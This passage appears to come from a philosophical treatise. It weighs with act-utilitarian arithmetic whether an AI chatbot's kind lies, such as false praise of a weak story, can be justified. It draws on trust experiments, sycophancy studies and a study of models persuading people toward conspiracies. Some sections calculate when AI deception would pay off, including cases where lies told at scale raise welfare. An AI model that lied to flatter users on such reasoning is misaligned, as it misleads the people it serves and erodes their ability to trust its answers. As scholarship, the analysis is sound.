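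Sánchez and colleagues then asked students to fill in a survey every time they thought they had discovered a lie over ten weeks. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies, 61% of which they had discovered without suspecting anything beforehand. The researchers give the example of a man whose girlfriend tells him that she must study all weekend, and who later sees a photograph of her at a party. The students discovered 57% of the lies more than ten minutes after hearing them, and 21% after two days or more.

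These figures cover only the lies that people discovered, but p also depends on the lies they missed, and Sánchez and colleagues think there were many. If we include four more students who discovered no lies, the students discovered an average of about one lie each every four weeks. Research on lying suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average. If the students heard lies at that rate, they discovered roughly 2% or 3% of them. This estimate is very rough, because a few prolific liars tell most lies and the students may have been wrong about some of the 67. It also doesn't separate kind lies from selfish ones.

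Later evidence may show that a statement was false without showing that it was a lie. If twenty magazines reject the story, the writer learns that the praise was wrong, but she may decide that the system is a bad judge of fiction. She would then lose some trust in it that an honest answer would have kept. To discover the lie, she needs a reason to think the system knew the praise was wrong when offering it. An estimate of p therefore combines the chance that the hearer learns the truth with the chance that she then realizes the speaker knew it all along.

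### What changes when the speaker is an AI

Unlike a friend's spoken compliment, a chat system's praise often stays on record, so the writer can reread the exact words after the rejections arrive and show them to anyone. She can also rephrase her question about the story and ask again, try another company's model, or compare her answer with the one a friend received for a worse story. Few human critics face such comparisons. Researchers also test models for honesty, although Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that detectors trained on a model's internal activity work much better for some types of deception than for others.

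How often these opportunities lead to exposure depends on how often users check. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied this in a preregistered online experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list and received a false answer. One such answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. To check the answer, participants had either no tool, a small warning icon, a button they had to press before going on, or an optional button.

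People who used the highly conversational version found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational manner seems to keep people from making this assumption. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who could choose to verify did so.

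That is a high rate of checking, but we can't assume it holds for kind lies. The participants had a button for checking claims, some of which were bizarre, whereas no button could settle whether a short story is good. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were more likely to verify an AI search engine's answer when they were already sceptical of it, and that cues inviting them to verify did not increase verification. A writer who has just read that her story is excellent has less reason than most to be sceptical.

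Flattery is also hard to notice. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) could not tell flattering answers from objective ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Flattering answers also made people trust the system more. In the 2025 version of the paper, they raised trust in the system's performance by 0.46 points, from about 4.7, and trust in its morals by 0.59, from about 4.4. Flattery need not involve a lie, but the lie about the story is flattery, so these results suggest that users may rarely discover such lies privately. The results do not help estimate L, because participants rated the system while they still took its answers at face value.

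### What a discovered lie does to trust

Experimenters often measure trust by asking people to risk money on a partner. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which 262 participants played seven rounds of such a game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money grew to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The researchers secretly controlled the partner's choices, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half the participants also received false messages before the two rounds with no return, such as a promise to return $12.

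Participants who had been treated badly but had received no false messages came to trust the partner again once the partner behaved well. Those who had received the false messages never fully did. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that deception lowered the long-run probability of passing the money by 0.37. A promise to return $9 from then on raised the probability of passing in the next round by 0.58 when the partner had sent no false messages, but by only about 0.07 after deception.

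This result probably overstates how much a kind lie damages trust, because the lying partner in the game was also taking the participant's money. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argue that earlier research confused the effects of deception with those of selfishness. In their basic experiment, a "sender" sees a coin land on heads and reports the result to a "receiver", who has no other information. If the receiver believes a true report, the sender gets $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver believes a false one, the sender gets $1.75 and the receiver $1. The receiver then learns the payoffs and what the sender did, and decides whether to entrust the sender with money. 56% of receivers trusted a sender who had lied for their benefit, but only 32% trusted one who had told the truth.

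In a later experiment with 457 people, Levine and Schweitzer separated trust in a person's good intentions from trust in their word. Participants learned that a sender had either told four lies that helped other people or told the truth all four times. Some participants then decided whether to entrust the sender with money, and 57% trusted the liar while 40% trusted the truth-teller. Others heard the sender say whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even, and could either rely on the claim or give up part of their possible winnings to check it. In this group, 37% relied on the liar's word and 57% relied on the truth-teller's. Levine has since said that "there's always some cost" to a liar's credibility.

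A person who asks an AI system about a story, a rash or a contract has to decide whether to rely on its answer or check it, so the jar is a better guide to L than the gift of money. The difference of 20 percentage points is also the right kind of figure, because it compares the liar with an honest speaker. Levine and Schweitzer's results suggest that people trusted the kind liars no less than they trusted strangers. In a pilot study whose participants knew nothing about the sender, 31% relied on the claim, which is not significantly different from the 37% who relied on the kind liars. The liars lost the extra credibility that a record of honesty would have earned them.

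Lying increased trust in the liar's intentions in the experiments described so far, but it may not do so for a critic. In those experiments, telling the truth left the receiver worse off. Levine and Schweitzer also compared people who lied to help someone with people who told the truth for the same reason. Participants rated the liars' benevolence at 5.25 and the truth-tellers' at 5.15 on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant difference. Tactful criticism is also a kind way of telling the truth, so a critic who can offer it would risk their credibility by lying without gaining any goodwill.

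However, an act-utilitarian should not count every loss of trust as a loss of welfare. Sidgwick observed that a general loss of confidence can sometimes be useful. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, who warn that sycophancy could be used to make people trust language models beyond the models' abilities. If many users already trust a system too much, a scandal would do some good by leading them to check advice they should have checked anyway. L is the harm from lost trust minus this benefit.

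### Experiments with machines that deceive

Experiments with machine deceivers agree only partly with Levine and Schweitzer. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed things to people either straightforwardly or with playful tricks like those of Turkish ice cream sellers. People enjoyed the tricks more and rated the tricking robot as more competent, but also as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Levine and Schweitzer's liars were seen as more benevolent, and the results may differ because the robot's tricks gave people only amusement.

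The experiment most relevant to public exposure is in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025). It concerns displays that show people outside a vehicle what the vehicle is about to do, and that might mislead them for everyone's benefit. Participants rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10. Their ratings were significantly lower when the researchers had told them that deception was possible, whether or not the display actually deceived anyone. Millions of users would get the same warning from a news report about an AI system's kind lies, though most of them had perhaps never been told one.

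People may nevertheless approve of some machine lies in principle. The Star's *Sweet little lies* (2024) reports that researchers at George Mason University surveyed almost 500 people about robots that deceive. Most were willing to accept a health-care robot that lied to protect a patient from unnecessary pain, but they were less tolerant of robots that misrepresented their own capabilities or secretly watched people. The scenarios were hypothetical, and someone who approves of lying to a patient could still trust the robot less once they are the patient. Repeating the jar experiment with a chatbot as the kind liar would test L better than any of these studies.

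### A break-even point of one in a million

Any one lie may be very unlikely to cause a public scandal, but a system with millions of users could tell many lies. Suppose each lie has a 0.1% chance of public exposure, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 lies all escape public exposure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one exposure. ChatGPT's users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a system of that size that lied in one reply out of a million would tell 1,000 lies in less than ten hours.

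The 63% is not the risk of any particular lie. An act-utilitarian who is considering one more lie still has to use 0.001, and whether that is low enough depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that a public exposure would cost each of 100 million users 0.01 units of welfare. One unit is what the writer gained from false praise compared with tactful criticism, so each user would lose a hundredth of that, perhaps the bother of double-checking one answer. Added together, these small losses make L₂ equal to 1 million. With B = 1 and no other costs, the lie breaks even when

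p₂ × 1,000,000 = 1

so p₂ must be below one in a million. At a probability of 0.001, the speaker would be risking an expected loss of 1,000 units to gain 1.

The other harms lower the limit further. With S at 0.3 and C at 0.1, as in the original example, 0.6 units of benefit remain to weigh against the loss of trust. If there is also a 5% chance that the writer finds out privately, which would do 10 units of harm, the remainder falls by 0.5 to 0.1. The lie then has better expected results than honesty only if the chance of public exposure is below one in ten million. These figures are invented, but the limit will be very low whenever a lie benefits one person slightly and its exposure would harm a vast number of people even a little.

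### Showing that the probability is low enough

The rule of three in statistics says that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p fails to occur in n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A speaker would therefore have to tell about three million lies without exposure to show at 95% confidence that p₂ is no higher than one in a million.

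A speaker whose lies met the limit could easily fail this test. If the true probability were exactly one in a million, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the three million lies became public. To have a 95% chance of passing, the speaker would need a true probability of about one in 58 million. The speaker would also have to tell the three million lies before having the evidence that was supposed to justify them.

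Act-utilitarianism does not demand 95% confidence, because Smart's rational agent acts on expected results, and for that an average estimate of p₂ is enough. If the speaker begins by treating every value of p₂ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Laplace's formula gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n lies without exposure, so about one million such lies would be enough. A speaker who began by believing that exposure was extremely unlikely would need fewer, or none. But the estimate would then rest mostly on that belief, and the speaker would need grounds for it.

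A company could get some evidence about the chance that a lie would be found out without having its model lie. It could count how often the model's honest mistakes reach the news, because people have to notice that a statement is false before they can call it a lie. The count would not show how often people would conclude that the model had known the statement was false.

The chance of being found out is also hard to estimate because lies can be discovered long after they are told. The students in Park's study had often learned of lies weeks or months later, and a saved transcript can become evidence after years. Even if three million lies told last month have not yet caused a scandal, some of them still may.

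### When exposures come together

These calculations treat exposures as independent, but for copies of one model they probably are not. A leaked instruction could reveal a whole practice of kind lying at once, or one reported case could lead thousands of users to check their own transcripts. Suppose that a single event would expose every lie together, and that it has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the system told three million lies in a month, the probability that none would be exposed that month would be about 99.9%. Anyone who then applied the rule of three would conclude that each lie had less than a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, when over the next year the chance would be about one in a hundred. The rule assumes three million independent trials, but the speaker would have observed only one practice for a month.

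Correlation can also strengthen the case for lying. If all the lies come out together, the public may lose trust only once, while every lie adds its own benefit. At 0.6 units each, after accounting for S and C but leaving private discoveries aside, three million lies would produce 1.8 million units of welfare. This exceeds the assumed loss of 1 million units from one exposure, so the practice would increase total welfare even if exposure were certain.

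This argument assumes that L₂ stays at 1 million regardless of the number of lies. But people would react more strongly to news of three million lies than to news of one. If each of the 100 million users lost 0.018 units instead of 0.01, the whole gain would disappear. The trust experiments don't help much in choosing between those two numbers, because nobody who lied to be kind in Levine and Schweitzer's work told more than four lies.

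### If the public forgives kind lies

Forgiveness would matter more than any better estimate of p₂. If exposure harmed each user by only 0.0001 units, L₂ would be 10,000, the break-even probability would rise to one in 10,000, and 30,000 lies without exposure would be enough under the rule of three. If the news made people think better of the system, as Levine and Schweitzer's first receivers thought better of the liar, L₂ might be negative, and exposure would count in favour of the lie.

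Those receivers, however, knew why the sender had lied, because the experimenters showed them the payments. Participants also forgave some self-interest. In another of the experiments, 59% trusted a sender whose lie had benefited both the sender and someone else, against 36% who trusted a sender who had told the truth in the same situation. But senders who lied to benefit themselves at the other person's expense got a benevolence rating of 2.54, compared with 5.25 for those who lied to help.

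Users who discovered that a chatbot had praised bad work could not see whom the lie was meant to benefit. They would know, however, that the company behind it profits when people come back. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people more likely to say they would return. Some users would therefore assume that a kindly meant lie had a commercial motive, and withdraw their trust. The company could explain that the system had lied only for their good, but the lie itself would give them a reason to doubt the explanation.

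## How one false belief produces others

A lie can do harm even if nobody ever exposes it, because the hearer goes on to use what she was told. The writer who hears that her weak story is excellent may conclude that good magazines will want it, or that she could make a living by writing, though the system asserted neither. S measures this harm. In the short-story example, S was set at 0.3 with no explanation of where such a number might come from.

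Discussing religious fictions, Sidgwick wrote that people naturally draw inferences from what a speaker tells them, and that "we may clearly foresee that they will be drawn". A candid person tries to make both the statement and the inferences true. Some religious teachers claimed that they only had to make the inferences true, because a fiction could lead ordinary people to a truth they would not otherwise grasp. Similarly, a kind critic who falsely tells a writer that her story is excellent may hope she will infer that she should keep writing, which may be true. But it is just as natural for her to infer that she should send the story out at once, and the critic can foresee that too.

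A false belief also does harm through what people fail to do. Sam Harris argues, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), that deceived friends may fail to solve problems they could have solved with good information. In the example, the obvious loss is the second draft the writer never attempts, though B may already include it.

### From belief to action

The hearer first has to accept the falsehood. Sundar's experiment on false health answers showed how readily people believe a conversational chatbot. Sundar told McVerry that the chatbot's answers seem tailored because they address the user's particular question. Praise that mentions the writer's characters and her last paragraph would presumably seem more tailored, and so more believable, than a stock compliment.

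Acceptance can then change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. Participants considered hypothetical disputes in one, and in the other discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not. On seven-point scales, flattery raised people's belief that they had been in the right by 2.04 points in the hypothetical disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 0.49 points. An answer about past behaviour therefore affected plans for the future, which makes S larger. The smaller figures are the better guide because they come from live conversations about real conflicts, though they still measure intentions rather than actions.

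*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to think that S may be small for many everyday decisions. People's choices tended to converge after they talked to the AI. They converged less when the researchers made the model more flattering, but the extra flattery did not make choices diverge on average. Consulting the ordinary model, which also used measurably flattering language, made choices more accurate on average where there was a correct answer. This result is less relevant because it shows the benefit of consulting an AI at all, whereas S depends on the difference between a flattering answer and an honest one.

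Flattery also doesn't always make people more confident than honesty does. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an AI that had one of four personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the personas. However, it fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline model. The evidence for a difference in how often confidence fell was borderline after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. If the difference is real, it matters for a writer about to send out a weak story, who needs to become less confident.

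### What a round of rejections costs

Suppose the writer's degree of belief that her story is good would be 0.4 after the tactful criticism and 0.8 after the lie. Suppose too that a belief of 0.4 gives her a 40% chance of deciding as someone who thinks the story good would decide. Such a person submits it with probability 0.9. Someone who thinks it is not good submits it with probability 0.2, perhaps to try her luck. Her chance of submitting is then

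after criticism: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

after the lie: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The lie raises the chance that she submits the story by 0.28, and because the story is weak, that round of submissions will fail. If a failed round lowers her welfare by 5 units through fees, waiting and disappointment, S is 0.28 × 5 = 1.4. That exceeds the direct gain of 1, so the lie does more harm than good even if nobody ever discovers it. If a failed round lowers her welfare by only 3 units, S is 0.84, which leaves 0.16 units of the gain to cover everything else. With C at 0.1 and L at 10, the lie would then be justified only if the chance of exposure were below 0.6%.

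For the original figure of 0.3 for S to hold, a failed round would have to harm the writer by only about 1.07 units, which means that twenty rejections would hurt her hardly more than the lie pleased her. An experienced author might take them that lightly, but a beginner who has just been told that her story is excellent may not.

### Blaming the editors

When the rejections arrive, the writer has to explain them, perhaps by a weak story or unfair editors. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.1 that editors are unfair, however good her story is. She also gives a run of rejections a probability of 0.1 if the story is good and the editors are fair, and 0.9 otherwise.

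Bayes' rule says how strongly she should now believe that the editors are unfair. It divides the probability that they are unfair and she gets the rejections, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, by the total probability of the rejections. After honest criticism, she gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the story being good and the editors fair. After the lie, that probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. So her belief in unfair editors becomes

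after criticism: 0.09 / (0.36 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.612 ≈ 0.15

after the lie: 0.09 / (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.324 ≈ 0.28

If the system has lied to her, the same letters leave her almost twice as suspicious of the editors who sent them, even though the system said nothing about editors. She has reasoned correctly from what she was told, without vanity or carelessness.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) explains the general pattern. People usually test a belief together with side assumptions, and under probability theory a failed prediction counts against both. When the central belief is strongly held, the blame shifts to the weaker assumptions, even without wishful thinking. Gershman takes examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams blamed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. Le Verrier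 later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The method was the same both times. The writer's method is also sound, but she starts from a false belief that the lie gave her.

The rejections also correct her belief less than one might expect. After a full round of them, the same calculation puts her belief that the story is good at about 0.12 if she heard the criticism, but 0.44 if she heard the lie. The deceived writer is still slightly more confident than the honestly criticized writer was before sending anything out, so she is more likely to try again. With the same rule for submitting, the chance that she goes through both a first and a second round is about 0.76 × 0.51 = 0.39 after the lie and 0.48 × 0.28 = 0.14 after the criticism. The lie therefore adds another 0.25 failed rounds on average. At 3 units a round, this raises S from 0.84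 to about 1.6, so a lie that passed when the speaker looked only one round ahead now fails.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the writer might decide the system is a poor judge of fiction. She would then think less of the system instead of the editors, which would reduce the harm counted in S and increase the harm from lost trust. The more she trusts the system, the less likely she is to reach this conclusion, and the more she will blame the editors.

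### Lies that protect the first lie

The writer may well bring her next question to the same system. If she asks what to change before she submits the story, a useful answer would list the faults that the system has just hidden from her. The system could say that a second reading had changed its view, but that would be another lie. If she returns with twenty rejections and asks what went wrong, a system that keeps to its first answer has to blame something other than the story, and might itself suggest that the editors were unfair.

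Schulman, in *Truth and Consequences*, quotes a warning from the philosopher Sissela Bok that people who begin with white lies can come to tell more of them, and more serious ones. Calculation alone can lead an act-utilitarian speaker the same way. Suppose the speaker has told one lie and is then asked a second question. An honest answer would have been worth 3 units without the first lie, but it would now expose that lie and lose 10 units, so it is worth −7. A second lie worth −4 is now the better choice, although the speaker would have rejected it if the first answer had been honest. Before telling the first lie, the speaker should therefore count the likely harm from later lies against it.

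Language models have shown a related tendency to follow one mistake with others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, and found further false claims in the models' explanations. Asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. In those cases the models had the right answer available but gave a false one that fitted what they had already said, which comes close to the definition of a lie used here for AI speakers. Both models are now old. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar pattern in small open models, where one unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported, even after controlling for the difficulty of the topic. Neither paper studied deliberate lies told out of kindness, but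 both suggest that a falsehood early in a conversation may be followed by others.

### After a correction

Corrections do not reliably undo false beliefs, so S can keep growing after the writer learns the truth. Psychologists have tested this for decades with invented news reports. In the standard design, which *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes, participants read about a warehouse fire and the flammable liquids that someone had carelessly stored there. A later message says that the liquids were not the cause. When researchers then ask what could have caused the explosions, participants rely on the liquids less than they would have without the correction, but often more than people who never heard of them. This "continued influence effect" occurs even among people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed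 questions for Web-based measures*.

Corrected misinformation has a small effect on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation with a magnitude of only 0.05, which was barely significant. But corrections were less effective under several conditions, at least two of which apply to the writer. She found the source of the false information credible, and time passed before she learned the truth, since magazines can take months to reply. *You don’t have to tell a story!* likewise found that corrections had less effect after a delay, as people forgot them.

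A source's credibility may matter because it affects how readers first understand an event. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a report about a waterworks that had shut down after many fish died. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, citing either trusted journalists or bloggers with little credibility, and then withdrew the accusation. Readers who knew beforehand that the accusation came from a trusted journalist built it more firmly into their picture of what had happened, and it influenced their judgements more after the retraction. Learning about the source afterwards made no difference. The trust that lets a kind lie work may also make it harder to undo, so a trusted speaker can expect both a larger B and a larger S.

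*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) explains that people also find it easier to give up a false explanation when they have another to replace it. "Your story was not excellent" leaves the writer's rejections unexplained, whereas "the ending comes too early, and readers cannot tell the sisters apart" gives her a reason for them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. The system that told the lie might therefore be the best one to correct it, but it would have to reveal that it had lied.

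How much of a false belief survives a correction varies greatly between experiments. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, 85% of 366 participants moved their opinions in the direction of the misinformation. After the retraction, 251 people, about four-fifths of those who had moved, were still past the researchers' threshold for a biased opinion. But in *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in events that never happened, and that share fell to 6.8% after a debriefing and was 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* found that belief in fake news stories had declined a week after a detailed debriefing, though some people still remembered events they no longer believed had happened.

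The first of these results makes S larger, and the debriefings make it smaller. I would give the debriefings less weight for a kind lie, because nobody explains to a writer who collects rejections which of her beliefs came from a lie. The continued influence effect also has a limit. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence that retracted claims keep affecting people's impressions of a person, perhaps because those claims often stand alone, whereas the cause of a fire connects the other details in a report. The quality of the writer's story is more like the cause of the fire, since it explains what happens when she sends the story out.

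### Conspiracy theories and the limits of false persuasion

The fullest evidence on AI systems that deliberately produce false beliefs comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that had been instructed to argue either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the model was also allowed to invent evidence. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking.

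The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised people's belief in it by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size was not statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. However, arguments against a theory produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

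By this standard, the assumed 40-point rise in the writer's belief from one lie looks too high. But S compares the lie with honest criticism, which also changes what she believes. In the first experiment, the gap between the two groups was 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points. The probability of submitting is 0.7 higher for someone who thinks the story is good, so a gap of that size would raise the writer's probability of submitting by 0.7 × 0.257 ≈ 0.18. At 5 units a round, S for the first round would be 0.9 instead of 1.4, and the lie would narrowly pass if only S changed. But a lie she believed less would also please her less, so B would shrink too.

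In exploratory analyses, people who had heard arguments for one conspiracy theory also came to believe more in others that had not come up in the conversation, while arguments against a theory had the opposite effect. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people infer further false beliefs from a first one, and it makes S larger.

Participants did not penalize the model for misleading them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a conspiracy, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. People rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and its information as newer to them. They found it more collaborative, but no less biased. In the second experiment, the difference in trust was only marginally significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that the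 misleading model seemed friendlier because it agreed with people, who had chosen theories they found partly credible. False praise likewise seems friendlier than criticism. People who initially trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI, which had the full transcript, rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. These results lower S wherever a prompt and thorough correction is likely. They provide little evidence about a belief that has had months to influence decisions.

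In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before, but those in favour now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, the model did not, and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it complied, it was less persuasive than before. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged to mislead. An act-utilitarian must also count the false beliefs these produce, so banning lies would reduce S without removing it.

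The fourth experiment compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracies by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the conspiracies, lowering belief by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it.

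Arguments for a conspiracy had much less effect on what people were willing to post than arguments against one. After arguments against a conspiracy, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After arguments for it, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite significant, and did not change significantly with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputations. The weaker effect on posting makes S smaller, because a false belief that stays with one person cannot mislead others.

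The writer has less reason for such caution, since telling friends that an AI system loved her story is very different from telling them that the moon landing was a hoax. But if she sends them the story too, they can judge it for themselves.

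## How small lies add up when one system talks to millions

The writer who believes that her weak story is excellent may send it to twenty magazines, where an editor at each spends a minute or two on it. Even a single lie takes up that time, so the time belongs in S. But if false praise leads writers to submit hundreds of thousands of weak stories, magazines may take a year to answer anyone, or stop reading work by unknown writers. C covers harms like these, which appear only when speakers tell many such lies. The short-story example used 0.1 for C with no justification.

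A single act may be harmless even if many acts of its kind would do harm. Sidgwick's example was a bridge that an army may break by marching across, though nobody would say that a single traveller has a tendency to destroy it. He even allowed that a few exceptions to a useful rule might increase general happiness, as slight irregularities improve the metre of a poem. On this reasoning, a friend who falsely praises one manuscript adds nothing to the delay at the magazines, and C is zero.

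Many harms build up gradually, unlike the collapse of a bridge, and each act adds an amount that nobody notices. An act-utilitarian has to decide how much these amounts matter before deciding whether a speaker is more like the traveller or the army.

### Harms that nobody notices

In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover told a story about how small harms add up. A hundred hungry bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. The next week they have qualms, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, but because nobody can detect the pleasure lost with one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

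Glover concluded that each bandit has still done one lunch's worth of harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains his "principle of divisibility", which counts such an act as a fraction of the measurable harm rather than as nothing. Glover also described a "size illusion", in which people notice that their act makes no significant difference to a large problem and wrongly conclude that it makes no significant difference to anyone. A speaker could reason this way about false praise. One lie has no visible effect on publishing, but the writer who hears it may still lose a year because of it.

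In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) included ignoring imperceptible effects on very many people among his "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, until the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

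His commuter case is closer to the editors' position. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus saves a little time, but may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them would complain, but together they lose more than half an hour.

Parfit offered two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. The first is that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a great deal of suffering in total. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering, even if no member alone harms anyone. He thought the second less controversial. Many people believe that a lone torturer who pressed the button when the victims were already in pain from natural causes would do nothing wrong.

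The second explanation is awkward for act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by the difference that act makes. Parfit withdrew it in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, where he now thought that the effects of single acts were enough. If a torturer's nephew presses the button once, he argued, it cannot matter whether other torturers or lightning had already half-primed the machines, because the victims suffer the same increase either way. By the same argument, C depends on how much damage false praise has already done, whoever did it, so an AI system's first lie to a beginner may add to damage that kind teachers and friends have been doing for centuries.

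### The chance of crossing a threshold

Sometimes a single act really does make no difference, even an imperceptible one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that such acts can still have bad expected results. His main example is a shop where the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the order. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one more crate and one fewer. The expected harm is therefore

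1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale. The size of the crate cancels out, so the customer does not need to know it.

Kagan thought that all troubling cases of this kind, including the torturers' machines, involve thresholds. A victim says he is in no pain when no switches are turned and in agony when all thousand are. If every stage felt the same as the one before, he would have to give the same answer at each stage, and at the end he would still say he was in no pain. At least one turn of a switch must therefore change how he feels, even if he cannot tell the two stages apart by comparing them directly. A torturer who does not know which turn changes how the victim feels risks making that turn himself.

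The same method gives a value for C. Suppose that magazines will stop considering unknown writers if false praise reaches a certain number of people this year, and that this would reduce welfare by 1 million units. If the speaker thinks every number of other lies from 0 to 9,999,999 is equally likely, and the threshold is in that range, this lie has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the one that triggers the change. C is then 1,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.1, the figure in the short-story example.

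A speaker who knows more may get a very different answer. If the speaker knows that the year's total will fall millions short of the threshold, C is zero. If the total is sure to fall within 10,000 of the threshold on either side, with every number in that range about equally likely, one more lie has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of crossing it, and C is 50. A speaker can therefore arrive at a single number for C while knowing very little about other speakers.

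Kagan accepted that knowledge can remove the objection to an act. If a reliable informant tells a customer that the butcher's order goes up only when sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, buying the 67th does no harm through the butcher's order. People seldom know this much, but they often know something relevant. A magazine whose editors have spare reading time can handle more stories without changing its policy, and a speaker who knows this has reason to think the threshold is far away. Kagan's argument shows that a small chance of a large harm counts, but not that the chance is always large enough to outweigh the benefit.

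Others dispute Kagan's claim that there is always a threshold to cross. Nefsky argues that he dismissed the difficult cases too quickly. If there is no precise fact about which of two neighbouring outcomes is worse, a speaker cannot simply multiply a harm by the chance of causing it. Nye replies that an approach based on expected consequences can handle this imprecision. Nefsky distinguishes two ways of dealing with such cases. One is to show that a single act does, or at least might, make a difference. The other is to accept that it cannot and look for another reason against it. Act-utilitarianism judges an act only by the difference it makes, so it cannot use the second method and needs a reply like Nye's to succeed.

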